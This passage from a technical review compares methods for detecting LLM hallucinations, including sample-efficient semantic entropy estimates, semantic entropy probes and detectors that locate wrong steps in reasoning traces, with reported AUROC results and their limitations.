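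Even on short answers, the single-sample version does not always beat the plain probability of a low-temperature answer. It scored higher on average (0.70 against 0.64), but on Mistral it scored lower on three of the four datasets. Ciosek and colleagues labelled answers by word overlap with the reference, so labelling errors may partly explain small differences like these.

### Steering the samples towards other meanings

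Random sampling is inefficient when most answers repeat a meaning already seen. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hallucination Detection*, combine a similar Bayesian estimate with a search for answers with different meanings.

1. Generate one answer at random.
2. Remove each token of the answer in turn and measure how much this changes the meaning of the text. The larger the change, the more important the token.
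3. Replace an important token with one of the three most probable alternatives at its position.
4. Keep the text before the replacement and let the model write a new ending.
5. Compare the new answer with the others by entailment, and update the estimate.
6. Repeat the search from a randomly chosen earlier answer until the variance is low enough.

The guided search links the two families of detectors. Like CCP, it examines the alternative tokens at a position, but it also lets the model finish the sentence. It can therefore distinguish the two continuations of "She was" that CCP treats alike. "She was awarded the prize" joins the original answer's cluster, while "She was nominated for the prize but lost" starts a new one.

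The search adapts an earlier method, semantically diverse language generation (SDLG). Aichberger and colleagues proposed it in *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation*, which also contains the theoretical objection, mentioned earlier, to the first version of semantic entropy. Like the search, SDLG replaces selected tokens to obtain answers with different meanings, but it uses a fixed number of samples per question.

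Forcing the model to use an unlikely token makes rare meanings appear more often than they would at random. If r' is the new answer and t' the token substituted at position j, Sun and colleagues correct for this with the weight

$$w(r') = P(t' \mid t_{<j}, x)$$

which is the probability the model gave to the substituted token. A new answer that begins with a 0.05 token therefore counts one twentieth as much as an ordinary sample. The correction relies on assumptions about how the search selects tokens, taken from the work on SDLG.

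Sun and colleagues also avoid the training questions that Ciosek and colleagues need. They set the prior for the number of meanings from the first answer alone, using a weighted perplexity

$$\lambda = \exp\left(-\frac{\sum_j w_j \ln P(t_j \mid t_{<j}, x)}{\sum_j w_j}\right)$$

where w_j is the importance of token j. If only one token matters and it has a probability of 0.5, λ is 2, so the prior is centred on about two meanings. If its probability is 0.1, λ is 10. This adapts the prior to each question, but a single unusual first answer can shift it considerably.

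The experiments used Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B on four collections of questions. The next table gives AUROCs averaged over the 12 combinations of model and collection. For the adaptive method, the number of samples is an average over questions.

| Method | 2 samples | 5 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Semantic entropy with SDLG | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Adaptive method with guided search | 0.80 | 0.86 |

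Sun and colleagues report that the method needs about 50% fewer samples at small budgets and improves AUROC by 12.6% on average. The 50% figure fits the table, where two adaptive samples match five ordinary ones. The 12.6% is a relative gain over SDLG with two samples, where AUROC rises by about 0.09, from 0.71 to 0.80. With five samples, the relative gain is 6.3%.

An ablation with Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA suggests that no single component explains the gain. With two samples, the full method scored 0.855. The score fell to 0.823 without the guided search, 0.812 with a simpler prior, and 0.798 with the same number of samples for every question. Ordinary semantic entropy scored 0.759. Giving some questions more samples than others seems to matter at least as much as steering the samples.

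The number of samples an operator saves depends on the mix of questions. On CoQA, which consists of questions about supplied passages, many questions needed only one or two samples, but on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, most used nearly the maximum. Sun and colleagues set the variance limit to reach a chosen average number of samples, so a system that receives harder questions than expected will draw more samples than planned.

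All these scores need to be read with caution because of how the questions were labelled. GPT-4.1 judged three sampled answers per question, and the question counted as a hallucination if any of them contradicted the correct answer. If each sample independently had a 70% chance of being right, the question would still be labelled a hallucination about two thirds of the time. The label therefore depends partly on whether the answers vary, which semantic entropy also measures. This probably raises the AUROC of all methods that compare samples, and may particularly favour a method that searches for rare wrong answers. The scores don't measure how well the method would judge a single main answer.

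Some scores also rest on very few correct answers. Llama 2 7B's AUROC on SimpleQA was 0.959, but it hallucinated on 98.5% of the questions by this definition.

The guided search needs fewer samples than ordinary sampling but more control over the model. The program must read the token probabilities, insert a chosen token and have the model continue from there. It must also make one similarity comparison per token to find the important positions, which adds little overhead for a short answer but could add up for a long one. Sun and colleagues describe all overhead beyond sampling as negligible in their experiments.

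### Predicting semantic entropy from one pass

In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict whether the semantic entropy of a question is high or low. Its input is the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that a layer of the network computes at each token. Once trained, the probe can be used without sampling.

To train it, they first have the model answer each training question by greedy decoding and store the hidden state at one layer and one token. They then draw ten samples at temperature 1 and compute the discrete semantic entropy. A threshold γ divides the questions into a low group and a high group. They choose the threshold that minimises

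$$\sum_{i \in \text{low}}(H_i - \bar{H}_{\text{low}})^2 + \sum_{i \in \text{high}}(H_i - \bar{H}_{\text{high}})^2$$

where H_i is the entropy of question i and the bars denote group averages. This puts the cut where the entropies within each group are as similar as possible. Logistic regression then finds weights v and a constant a for the formula

$$P(\text{high entropy} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(v \cdot h + a))}$$

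where h is the hidden state. At use, the program inserts the stored numbers into this formula, which takes almost no time compared with generating even one token.

Kossen and colleagues tested the probe on the hidden state at two positions, the last token of the answer and the last token of the question. The probe was only slightly less accurate at the end of the question, where it can estimate the uncertainty before the model has written anything. A system could use that estimate to refuse a question or to decide whether sampling is worthwhile.

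On short answers, the probes predicted high or low semantic entropy with AUROCs between about 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model, dataset and layer. These scores measure agreement with semantic entropy, not with the truth. Some of the highest values may be due to the many yes-or-no questions in BioASQ, which allow few different meanings, so a probe can do well just by recognising the type of question.

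A further experiment gives better evidence that the probe responds to uncertainty. Llama 2 7B answered TriviaQA questions with and without a passage containing the answer. With the passage, its accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe had not been trained on questions with passages, but its predicted probability of high entropy also fell, from a typical value of around 0.9.

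### Probes on familiar and unfamiliar questions

The obvious alternative is an accuracy probe, which uses the same hidden states but learns from labels that mark each answer as correct or incorrect. Kossen and colleagues found that the two kinds of probe detected hallucinations about equally well when the training and test questions came from the same dataset. The average difference in AUROC ranged from 0.02 in favour of accuracy probes to 0.03 in favour of entropy probes.

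The entropy probes had a higher AUROC than accuracy probes on datasets absent from training. The table shows the differences.

| Model | Type of answer | Advantage in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | A few words | 0.105 |
| Phi-3 Mini | A few words | 0.099 |
| Llama 2 7B | A few words | 0.077 |
| Llama 2 70B | A few words | 0.079 |
| Llama 2 70B | One sentence | 0.022 |
| Llama 3 70B | One sentence | 0.062 |

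Kossen and colleagues suggest that semantic entropy is easier to read from the hidden state because it is a property of the model, while correctness also depends on the outside world. Accuracy probes may instead learn features of one dataset, such as which subjects the model answers accurately, that do not help on other datasets. Neither explanation has been proven directly, though the probes predicted entropy more accurately than correctness.

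Entropy probes need less computation than semantic entropy computed from ten samples, but they scored lower on unfamiliar datasets. These results cover models from 2023 and 2024 and may not hold for newer ones, because detectors with access to internal states did not reliably outperform those without it in the 2026 *OpenHalDet* benchmark. That finding concerns such detectors in general and is not a direct retest of entropy probes.

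A probe also requires more access than any other method described so far, because it takes as input the model's hidden states, the numbers computed inside the network, which commercial providers rarely expose. Each model needs its own probe, since hidden states are structured differently in other models, and training requires ten samples for every training question. Semantic Token Clustering also works from a single pass, but needs only token probabilities and no sampled training data.

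The two ways of saving samples can be combined. Ciosek and colleagues point out that their estimator is compatible with probes. It could, for example, produce a probe's training labels from fewer samples per question.

### Errors that carry over from semantic entropy

A better estimate of semantic entropy cannot detect errors that semantic entropy itself misses. If a model gives the same wrong answer with a probability of 0.97, the Bayesian estimate will be low after very few samples, and the adaptive rule will stop early. These methods therefore draw the fewest samples for errors that the model repeats. The guided search may find an answer with a different meaning, but the weighting reduces that answer's influence because the model assigned it a low probability.

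The probe has the same problem because its training labels repeated errors "low entropy", just like correct answers that the model repeats. An accuracy probe could in principle learn to recognise such errors, since its labels mark them as wrong. Entropy probes don't need correctness labels and transferred better to new datasets, but they lack this potential advantage.

Clustering mistakes also carry over, and can matter more with fewer samples. Suppose a question has two possible meanings and the only two samples are a full date and a bare year. If the classifier separates them, as in the BSkyB example from Farquhar and colleagues, the expected entropy without token probabilities is 0.55, compared with 0.33 if it groups them. Ciosek and colleagues found that the classifier occasionally put even identical answers into different groups, and corrected this in their code. A probe trained on faulty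 labels may learn to treat every question about a date as uncertain.

Finally, the result is still one score for the whole question. A probe applied to the last token of the question gives the same score whatever answer follows. If the probe is applied to the end of the answer, its score can vary with the wording, but its training label still comes from the variation among ten complete answers. For a biography with 38 claims, neither probe indicates which claim is doubtful. Drawing fewer samples doesn't help either, because almost every long answer still forms its own cluster.

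## Why the scores do not show which reasoning step is wrong

Many LLMs write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and one wrong step can make all the later ones wrong. To check or repair the reasoning, a user needs to find the first wrong step. Semantic entropy does not identify it because it gives one number for a whole set of answers. CCP scores single words, but these scores do not combine into a reliable score for a step.

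### One number for a whole set of answers

Take a simple problem. A hall has 12 rows of 15 seats. The organisers reserve 40 seats and sell half of the rest for €8 each. How much money do they take? A correct solution has four steps:

1. The hall has 12 × 15 = 180 seats.
2. Without the reserved seats, 180 − 40 = 140 remain.
3. The organisers sell 140 / 2 = 70 seats.
4. They take 70 × 8 = €560.

Suppose a model solves the problem ten times. Six solutions end with €560. Three end with €520 because they miscalculate 12 × 15 as 170 in the first line, and one ends with €720 because it leaves out the reserved seats. The simplest way to apply semantic entropy is to cluster the solutions by their final answers alone. This gives clusters of 6, 3 and 1, with an entropy of 0.90. The entropy would be the same if the three €520 solutions had made their mistake in the last line instead of the first. The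 formula uses only the cluster sizes, so the result contains no information about the steps.

Agreement on the final answer does not show that the steps are right either. The survey *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) points out that inconsistent rationales can lead to the same conclusion. For example, a solution with two errors that cancel out falls in the same cluster as a correct one.

Comparing whole solutions by two-way entailment creates a different problem, because a single differing claim separates two long texts. Suppose each claim has a usual version that appears in a sample with probability 0.975, and that every other version appears only once. Two samples then agree on any one claim about 95% of the time, but they agree on all of 20 claims only 36% of the time. The table shows the resulting entropy in a typical set of ten samples.

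| Claims in the answer | Chance that two samples agree on all of them | Typical cluster sizes | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 10 | 0 |
| 5 | 77% | 9, 1 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 36% | 6 and four of 1 | 1.23 |
| 40 | 13% | 4 and six of 1 | 1.75 |
| 100 | 0.6% | ten of 1 | 2.30 |

The model is equally certain of each claim in every row, so the entropy rises only because the answers get longer. The entropy does not depend on how many claims are wrong, since the versions of the claims that the model usually gives could all be true or all be false. At 100 claims the entropy is at its maximum, and the score can no longer distinguish a good answer from a bad one. Real samples reach the maximum sooner because they also leave out claims and add new ones.

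Alvarez and Baheri (2026) object in *Where Does Reasoning Break?* that semantic entropy produces only one score per output and cannot locate the first error. They wrongly say the same of SelfCheckGPT, which scores each sentence against the samples. Its weakness on reasoning is that a sentence may have no counterpart in the other samples.

### Steps without a counterpart

The hall problem has a second correct solution. After finding that 140 seats remain, one can calculate that selling all of them would bring in 140 × 8 = €1,120, and then halve that amount. This solution does not include the number of seats sold. If most samples use it, the correct step "the organisers sell 70 seats" gets little support from them, just as a false statement would.

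Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution*, tried to match steps despite such differences. They rely on the fact that correct solutions often share some intermediate results, such as the 180 seats and the 140 remaining ones. Their simpler method compares a step t with every step t' of each sample s that reached the correct final answer. In one version, it keeps the highest similarity in each sample and averages these values over the set S of correct samples:

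$$c(t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\max_{t' \in s}\text{sim}(t, t')$$

An NLI model can measure the similarity. Suppose six samples are correct, four by the first route and two by the second. With a perfect similarity measure, "180 seats" scores 1, "the organisers sell 70 seats" scores 0.67, and "170 seats" scores 0. If only one of the six samples uses the first route, the correct step about 70 seats scores 0.17, not far above the score of an error.

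Their second method, GIBS, represents each solution as a graph of sub-questions and results. It finds the largest part that the graph shares with each correct solution and trains a small network to predict which steps belong to that part. The network needs samples and correct answers for training, but it can then score a new trace without them.

Liu and colleagues drew 20 solutions per question from Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4-reasoning and a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The table gives AUROCs for finding wrong steps, averaged over the three models.

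| Score | GSM8K (basic mathematics) | MoreHopQA (questions that combine several facts) | MATH (competition mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| NLI, average over a sample's steps | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| NLI, closest step in each sample | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| GIBS | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.62 |

Looking for the closest step works fairly well on basic mathematics, where there are few ways to reach the answer. On the harder datasets, it is only a little better than guessing. GIBS does better, but on MATH it still ranks a wrong step as safer than a correct one almost 40% of the time.

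The graphs do support the idea that correct solutions have a common core. Over 1,000 graphs, the average share that a solution had in common with correct ones was typically about 0.8 if the solution was correct and 0.4 if it was wrong. Liu and colleagues also found that models corrected up to 13.5% more of their wrong answers when given the step scores than when told only that the answers were wrong.

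A larger obstacle is that both methods build their reference from samples with a correct final answer. This works for diagnosing failures on a test set, but in ordinary use nobody knows which samples are correct. Liu and colleagues tried replacing the known answers with a majority vote on MoreHopQA. The AUROC of GIBS barely changed for Phi-4-reasoning (0.66) and fell from 0.81 to 0.78 for the DeepSeek model. For Llama it fell from 0.65 to 0.57, because only about 28% of the solutions chosen by majority vote overlapped with the correct ones. If most samples share an error, that error becomes part of the reference and the correct steps look suspicious.

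### Drawing new versions of each step

Another approach is to keep the trace up to a certain step and have the model write that step again ten times. All ten versions continue the same partial solution, so they can be compared without matching steps across different solutions. The entropy over their meanings gives a score for that step.

*Reasoning with Confidence* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) used this design to apply semantic entropy and two other sampling scores to steps, with ten alternatives per position. The amount of computation depends on whether the model stops after the new step or continues to the end. The figures below are for a trace of 40 steps with 200 tokens each.

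| What the model generates | Extra tokens | Multiple of the original trace |
|---|---|---|
| Ten new traces | 80,000 | 10 |
| Ten versions of each step | 80,000 | 10 |
| Ten continuations from each step to the end | 1,640,000 | 205 |

Resampling only the individual steps takes no more tokens than sampling ten whole traces. The model can also generate all 400 versions in parallel, because the original trace supplies the text before each one. However, every request must include that preceding text, so the saving depends on caching it.

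Different versions of a step can be equally correct. After the second step of the hall problem, half the versions of the next step might calculate the 70 sold seats and the other half the €1,120. These form two clusters with an entropy of 0.69, although neither contains an error. Fadeeva and colleagues call this claim type uncertainty. The redrawn steps also build on any earlier mistake. If the trace wrongly says that the hall has 170 seats, all ten versions of the next step may correctly subtract 40 and get 130, which gives an entropy of zero.

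Continuing each solution to the end avoids the first problem because the final answers can be compared whatever route the model takes. Suppose six of ten solutions written from the beginning end with €560, but none of those continued after "170 seats" do. If €560 is known to be correct, the drop shows that the first step caused the failure. Otherwise, a sudden change in the final answers shows only which step determined the answer, and that answer may be correct.

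Developers of process reward models, which are separate LLMs that score each step, use such continuations to label training data for problems with known answers. Ni and colleagues cite the amount of computation these continuations require as a drawback. A program could reduce it by testing the middle of the trace first and then repeatedly halving the remaining range. This tests at most six positions instead of 40 and uses about a quarter of the tokens, but it works only if the share of correct continuations drops once and stays low.

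Even ten traces may be too many to sample. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) describes repeated sampling as prohibitive when one reasoning pass already takes thousands of tokens. Its method uses a single trace, counting phrases that express doubt, such as "perhaps", and phrases that introduce a check, such as "let me verify". It then combines the ratio of the two counts with the model's stated confidence. The result is again one score for the whole trace.

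### From CCP's word scores to a step

CCP already scores every content word in the original trace. Its usual formula, one minus the product of the word scores, works poorly for comparing steps of different lengths. A step with 60 content words that each score 0.99 has an uncertainty of 0.45. A short step with one doubtful word that scores 0.60 and four that score 1.00 has an uncertainty of 0.40, so the long step is rated more uncertain even though none of its words is seriously in doubt.

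Other ways of combining the words have different faults:

| Step | One minus the product | Average word uncertainty | Highest word uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 words at 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 5 words, one at 0.60 and four at 1 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| 60 words, one at 0.60 and 59 at 1 | 0.40 | 0.007 | 0.40 |

Averaging the uncertainty over a step removes the effect of length but almost hides a single doubtful word in a long step. Using the highest uncertainty in the step catches that word, but a single misleading score is then enough to flag the step. Fadeeva and colleagues found only small differences between these options on biographies, but the claims they tested were short, so the result may not carry over to long steps.

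*GUT* (2026) also notes that a plain average over a step misses local uncertainty. It averages only over selected tokens, such as the most uncertain ones or those at the beginning of the step. This is a sensible compromise between the average and the maximum, but it requires choosing what share of tokens to include. *GUT* uses ordinary token probabilities and entropies, so it does not test CCP itself.

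Even a perfect way of combining the word scores would not show whether a step follows from the steps before it. Suppose a solution to the hall problem does not account for the word "half" and continues "The organisers sell the remaining 140 seats." CCP's NLI model receives only words from the claim itself, not the problem or the earlier steps, so it cannot detect that the organisers sell only half of the seats. The error raises the score only if the LLM gave notable probability to a conflicting word, so the step looks safe if the LLM gave "140" a probability of 0.97.

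Ordinary token scores also reflect uncertainty between synonyms or between reasoning pathways, which CCP is designed to exclude. To avoid this problem, *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026) slightly changes the token embeddings and flags the tokens most sensitive to the changes, without repeated sampling. The method also flags uncertain tokens in correct responses, so a flagged token is worth checking but does not prove an error.

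In a reasoning trace, as in a biography, an early mistake can make later words look certain. Once a trace contains "170 seats", subtracting 40 correctly gives "130", and the model may give "130" a probability near 1. This does no harm if CCP flags "170" and the user needs only the first error. But if "170" also had a high probability, the later steps are unlikely to reveal the mistake.

*SELFDOUBT* notes that commercial reasoning services do not expose the probabilities of the reasoning tokens. Users therefore cannot compute CCP for the trace, even if the service provides probabilities for the final answer.

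### What counts as a wrong step

The subtraction in "170 − 40 = 130" is correct, but 130 is not the number of remaining seats, so whether the step is wrong depends on how a wrong step is defined. Studies handle such steps differently, so their results are hard to compare.

- In the test by Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*, the instructions ask an LLM to judge only the transition from the previous steps. By that standard, the subtraction is correct.
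- Alvarez and Baheri count the first wrong step and every step after it as wrong, even if a later step is plausible by itself.
- Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, use two labels. One marks a step that introduces incorrect or unsupported content, and the other marks whether the trace up to that point is in a hallucinated state.

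The choice of label greatly changes how many steps count as wrong. In the traces that Lu and colleagues collected from Llama 3.1 8B, 39% of steps were wrong under the first label and 59% under the second. For a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the shares were 14% and 28%. A detector that finds only new mistakes would look much worse under the second label, even though its scores would be the same.

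The second label also allows for recovery. A reasoning model may correct a mistake, after which the trace is sound again. A rule that counts every step after a mistake as wrong counts the correction as wrong too.

### Entropy over a judge's verdicts

Ye and colleagues applied semantic entropy to single reasoning steps by sampling judgments of a step instead of alternatives to it. Their method, CoT Entropy, is named after chain-of-thought (CoT) reasoning, or reasoning written out in steps.

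1. Give a second LLM, the judge, the problem, the preceding steps and the step to check.
2. Have the judge write a short critique and then answer whether the step contains an error. Repeat this ten times at temperature 1.
3. Group the outputs into two clusters by their verdict, "yes" or "no".
4. Add up the judge's probabilities for the verdicts in each cluster and compute the entropy.

The clustering needs no NLI model because there are only two possible verdicts. The method also avoids matching steps, since every critique concerns the same step.

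The score measures the judge's uncertainty about a step, so it does not show whether the step is wrong. Ten confident "yes" verdicts give an entropy of 0, as do ten confident "no" verdicts. If 70% of the probability is on "yes", the entropy is 0.61. Ye and colleagues therefore draw one more verdict at temperature 0.1 and use the entropy to estimate whether that verdict is correct. To find a wrong step, a user would need both the verdict and the entropy.

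The experiment used 150 problems from PRM800K, a dataset in which people labeled the steps of GPT-4's solutions to competition mathematics problems. The solutions had 1,152 steps, 129 of them wrong. The judge was Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct. The table shows how well each score separated the judge's wrong verdicts from its correct ones.

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| CoT Entropy | 0.68 |
| Similarity of the ten outputs, small embedding model | 0.66 |
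| Similarity of the ten outputs, larger embedding model | 0.62 |
| Random scores | 0.52 |
| Entropy without grouping by verdict | 0.41 |
| P(True) | 0.33 |

Grouping by verdict turns a misleading score into a useful one, but it beats the best embedding method by only 0.02. Counting verdicts without their probabilities worked less well than the full method, whereas Farquhar and colleagues found little difference between the two versions for short answers.

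The judge was weak. It classified about 77% of the steps correctly, while calling every step correct would have been right about 89% of the time. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.40. These figures imply that the judge found about two thirds of the wrong steps, but that about 70% of the steps it flagged were correct. Rejecting the most uncertain verdicts improved the F1 score, but a user would still have to check many false alarms.

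A stronger judge should help. Ni and colleagues found 95% agreement between DeepSeek-R1's verdicts and human labels for 17,067 PRM800K steps. However, they gave DeepSeek-R1 the correct final answer, which a judge in ordinary use would not have. Agreement is also easier to reach when most steps are correct.

CoT Entropy also takes a lot of computation. The judge generates 11 outputs per step, or 440 for a 40-step trace. At 100 tokens each, that makes 44,000 tokens, compared with 80,000 for ten new traces. But the judge has 72 billion parameters, so if the trace comes from an 8-billion-parameter model, the judge's tokens take about five times as much computation as the ten traces.

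### Detectors that use internal states

Several newer detectors score steps without sampling. They use a small classifier trained on numbers that the LLM already computes while writing the trace. Semantic entropy probes do this for a whole answer, but the detectors below are trained on labels for single steps.

| | Uncertainty heads | Streaming detection | Transport geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Ni and colleagues | Lu and colleagues | Alvarez and Baheri |
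| Input | Attention weights and the logits of the top candidates | Hidden states from one layer | Hidden states from the last layer |
| Source of step labels | DeepSeek-R1, or the LLM that wrote the trace | Claude 4.5 | Existing datasets |
| Score available | After each step | After each step | After the whole trace |

An uncertainty head is a small transformer with 9.8 million parameters. For each token, it takes as input the attention weights to the preceding one to three tokens and the logits of the most likely candidate tokens. It processes the tokens of a step together, averages the results, and outputs a probability that the step is wrong. The LLM stays unchanged. Since the head is about 800 times smaller than an 8-billion-parameter LLM, it adds little computation.

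Ni and colleagues trained heads on about 32,000 solutions to 10,800 mathematics problems, using Qwen3 8B and Phi-4 as the LLMs. They tested the heads on mathematics, planning and general knowledge. According to the paper, the heads match or outperform process reward models up to 810 times their size, and a head trained only on mathematics also works on the other two subjects. One version learns from the LLM's labels for its own steps, so it needs no human labels or stronger model. However, the training solutions had at most 256 new tokens, so the results may not hold for traces with thousands of tokens.

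Lu and colleagues studied longer traces, averaging 18 to 32 steps. Their detector takes a weighted average of the hidden states of the tokens in each step. Later tokens get more weight because their states also reflect the words before them, and the last token counts about 2.7 times as much as the first. A probe turns this average into a score for the step. A second probe combines the average with the step score to estimate whether the trace so far is in a hallucinated state.

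The dataset contains more than 200,000 steps from three models, on multi-step factual questions and reasoning puzzles. The last column below shows the accuracy of calling every step correct, calculated from the share of wrong steps in the whole dataset.

| Model | AUROC for wrong steps | Accuracy | Accuracy without a detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 80% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.87 | 79% | 64% |
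| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 0.93 | 93% | 86% |

These AUROCs are much higher than those from matching steps, but the labels, models and questions differ. The comparison methods in the same study also used internal states. Averaging the hidden states of the whole trace up to that point gave AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.90, so the weighting gave a modest but consistent gain.

At a fixed threshold, the detector found only 31 to 34% of the wrong steps in the first third of Llama's traces, but over 80% in the last third. This is probably partly because wrong steps are rarer near the beginning. Anyone looking for the first error may get no alarm until several later steps have built on it.

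The score for the trace so far has a related delay. In the examples Lu and colleagues examined, it rose quickly after a mistake but fell only after several correct steps. It can therefore indicate that a trace has gone wrong, but it is less useful for finding the exact step where the problem began or ended.

### A detector that does not transfer

Alvarez and Baheri try to locate the first error directly. They treat the hidden states of successive steps as points on a path and assume that an error makes the path leave the region of normal reasoning. A teacher network uses a trace's step labels to calculate what the correct steps have in common, then measures how far each step lies from those correct steps and how abruptly the path changes direction. The teacher cannot be used in practice because it needs the labels it is supposed to predict.

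A second network, the student, learns to reproduce the teacher's scores from the hidden states alone. It processes the completed trace in both directions. The table compares the student with a linear classifier on the hidden states and with token entropy.

| Measure and detector | ProcessBench | PRM800K | HaluEval | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, student | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
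| AUROC, linear classifier | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| AUROC, token entropy | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| First error located, student | 34% | 93% | 79% | 97% |
| First error located, linear classifier | 24% | 69% | 69% | 89% |
| First error located, token entropy | 46% | 44% | 42% | 69% |

The nearly perfect result on PRM800K may be misleading. Ye and colleagues note that annotators usually stop at the first error, so the wrong step is the last one in the labelled trace. A network that reads the trace in both directions could learn to recognise that a solution ends too early without recognising the mistake. On ProcessBench, the student ranks steps better than token entropy does but locates the first error less often, which contradicts the paper's claim that it outperforms the baselines in general.

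The student also fails on unfamiliar data. When Alvarez and Baheri trained it on three of the datasets and tested it on the fourth, its AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.63. On hidden states from a different LLM, its AUROC was between 0.33 and 0.59. The failure across LLMs is less surprising because each LLM arranges its hidden states differently, but the failure across datasets means that good results on one kind of problem do not justify using the detector on another.

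Their mathematical guarantee has a similar limit. It holds only if the first error moves the hidden states measurably away from those of correct steps. If the hidden states look the same for a wrong step as for a correct one, a method based on their geometry cannot detect the error.

### Access and comparison with sampling

Like semantic entropy probes, all these detectors need access to the model's internals, so they suit model providers and people who use open models. They also need thousands of labelled reasoning steps, though another LLM can supply the labels.

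*Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) predicts whether a step is correct from the activations of attention heads, the parts of the network that relate tokens to one another, and uses the prediction to guide the rest of the reasoning. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via its Computational Graph* builds a graph of the computation behind each step and trains a classifier on the graph's structure. *ChainUQ* (2026) argues that most trained detectors do not separate the final conclusion from the reasoning that supports it. It scores the conclusion first, then adjusts the score based on how consistent the reasoning is.

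Evidence that these detectors find wrong steps better than sampling does is still limited. Ni and colleagues included semantic entropy with redrawn steps among their baselines, and they describe earlier uncertainty scores as performing much worse than process reward models. Lu and colleagues compared their detector only with others that use internal states, and Alvarez and Baheri ran no sampling method. These last two studies show that one pass can provide useful step scores, but not how much accuracy a user gains or loses by not sampling.

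A high AUROC for steps also does not guarantee that a detector will find the first error in a long trace. Suppose it raises a false alarm on only 1% of correct steps, and the first error is at step 30. The chance that none of the 29 earlier steps triggers an alarm is 0.99 to the 29th power, or 75%, so in a quarter of such traces the first flagged step is a correct one. A stricter threshold reduces these false alarms but makes the detector more likely to miss the actual error.
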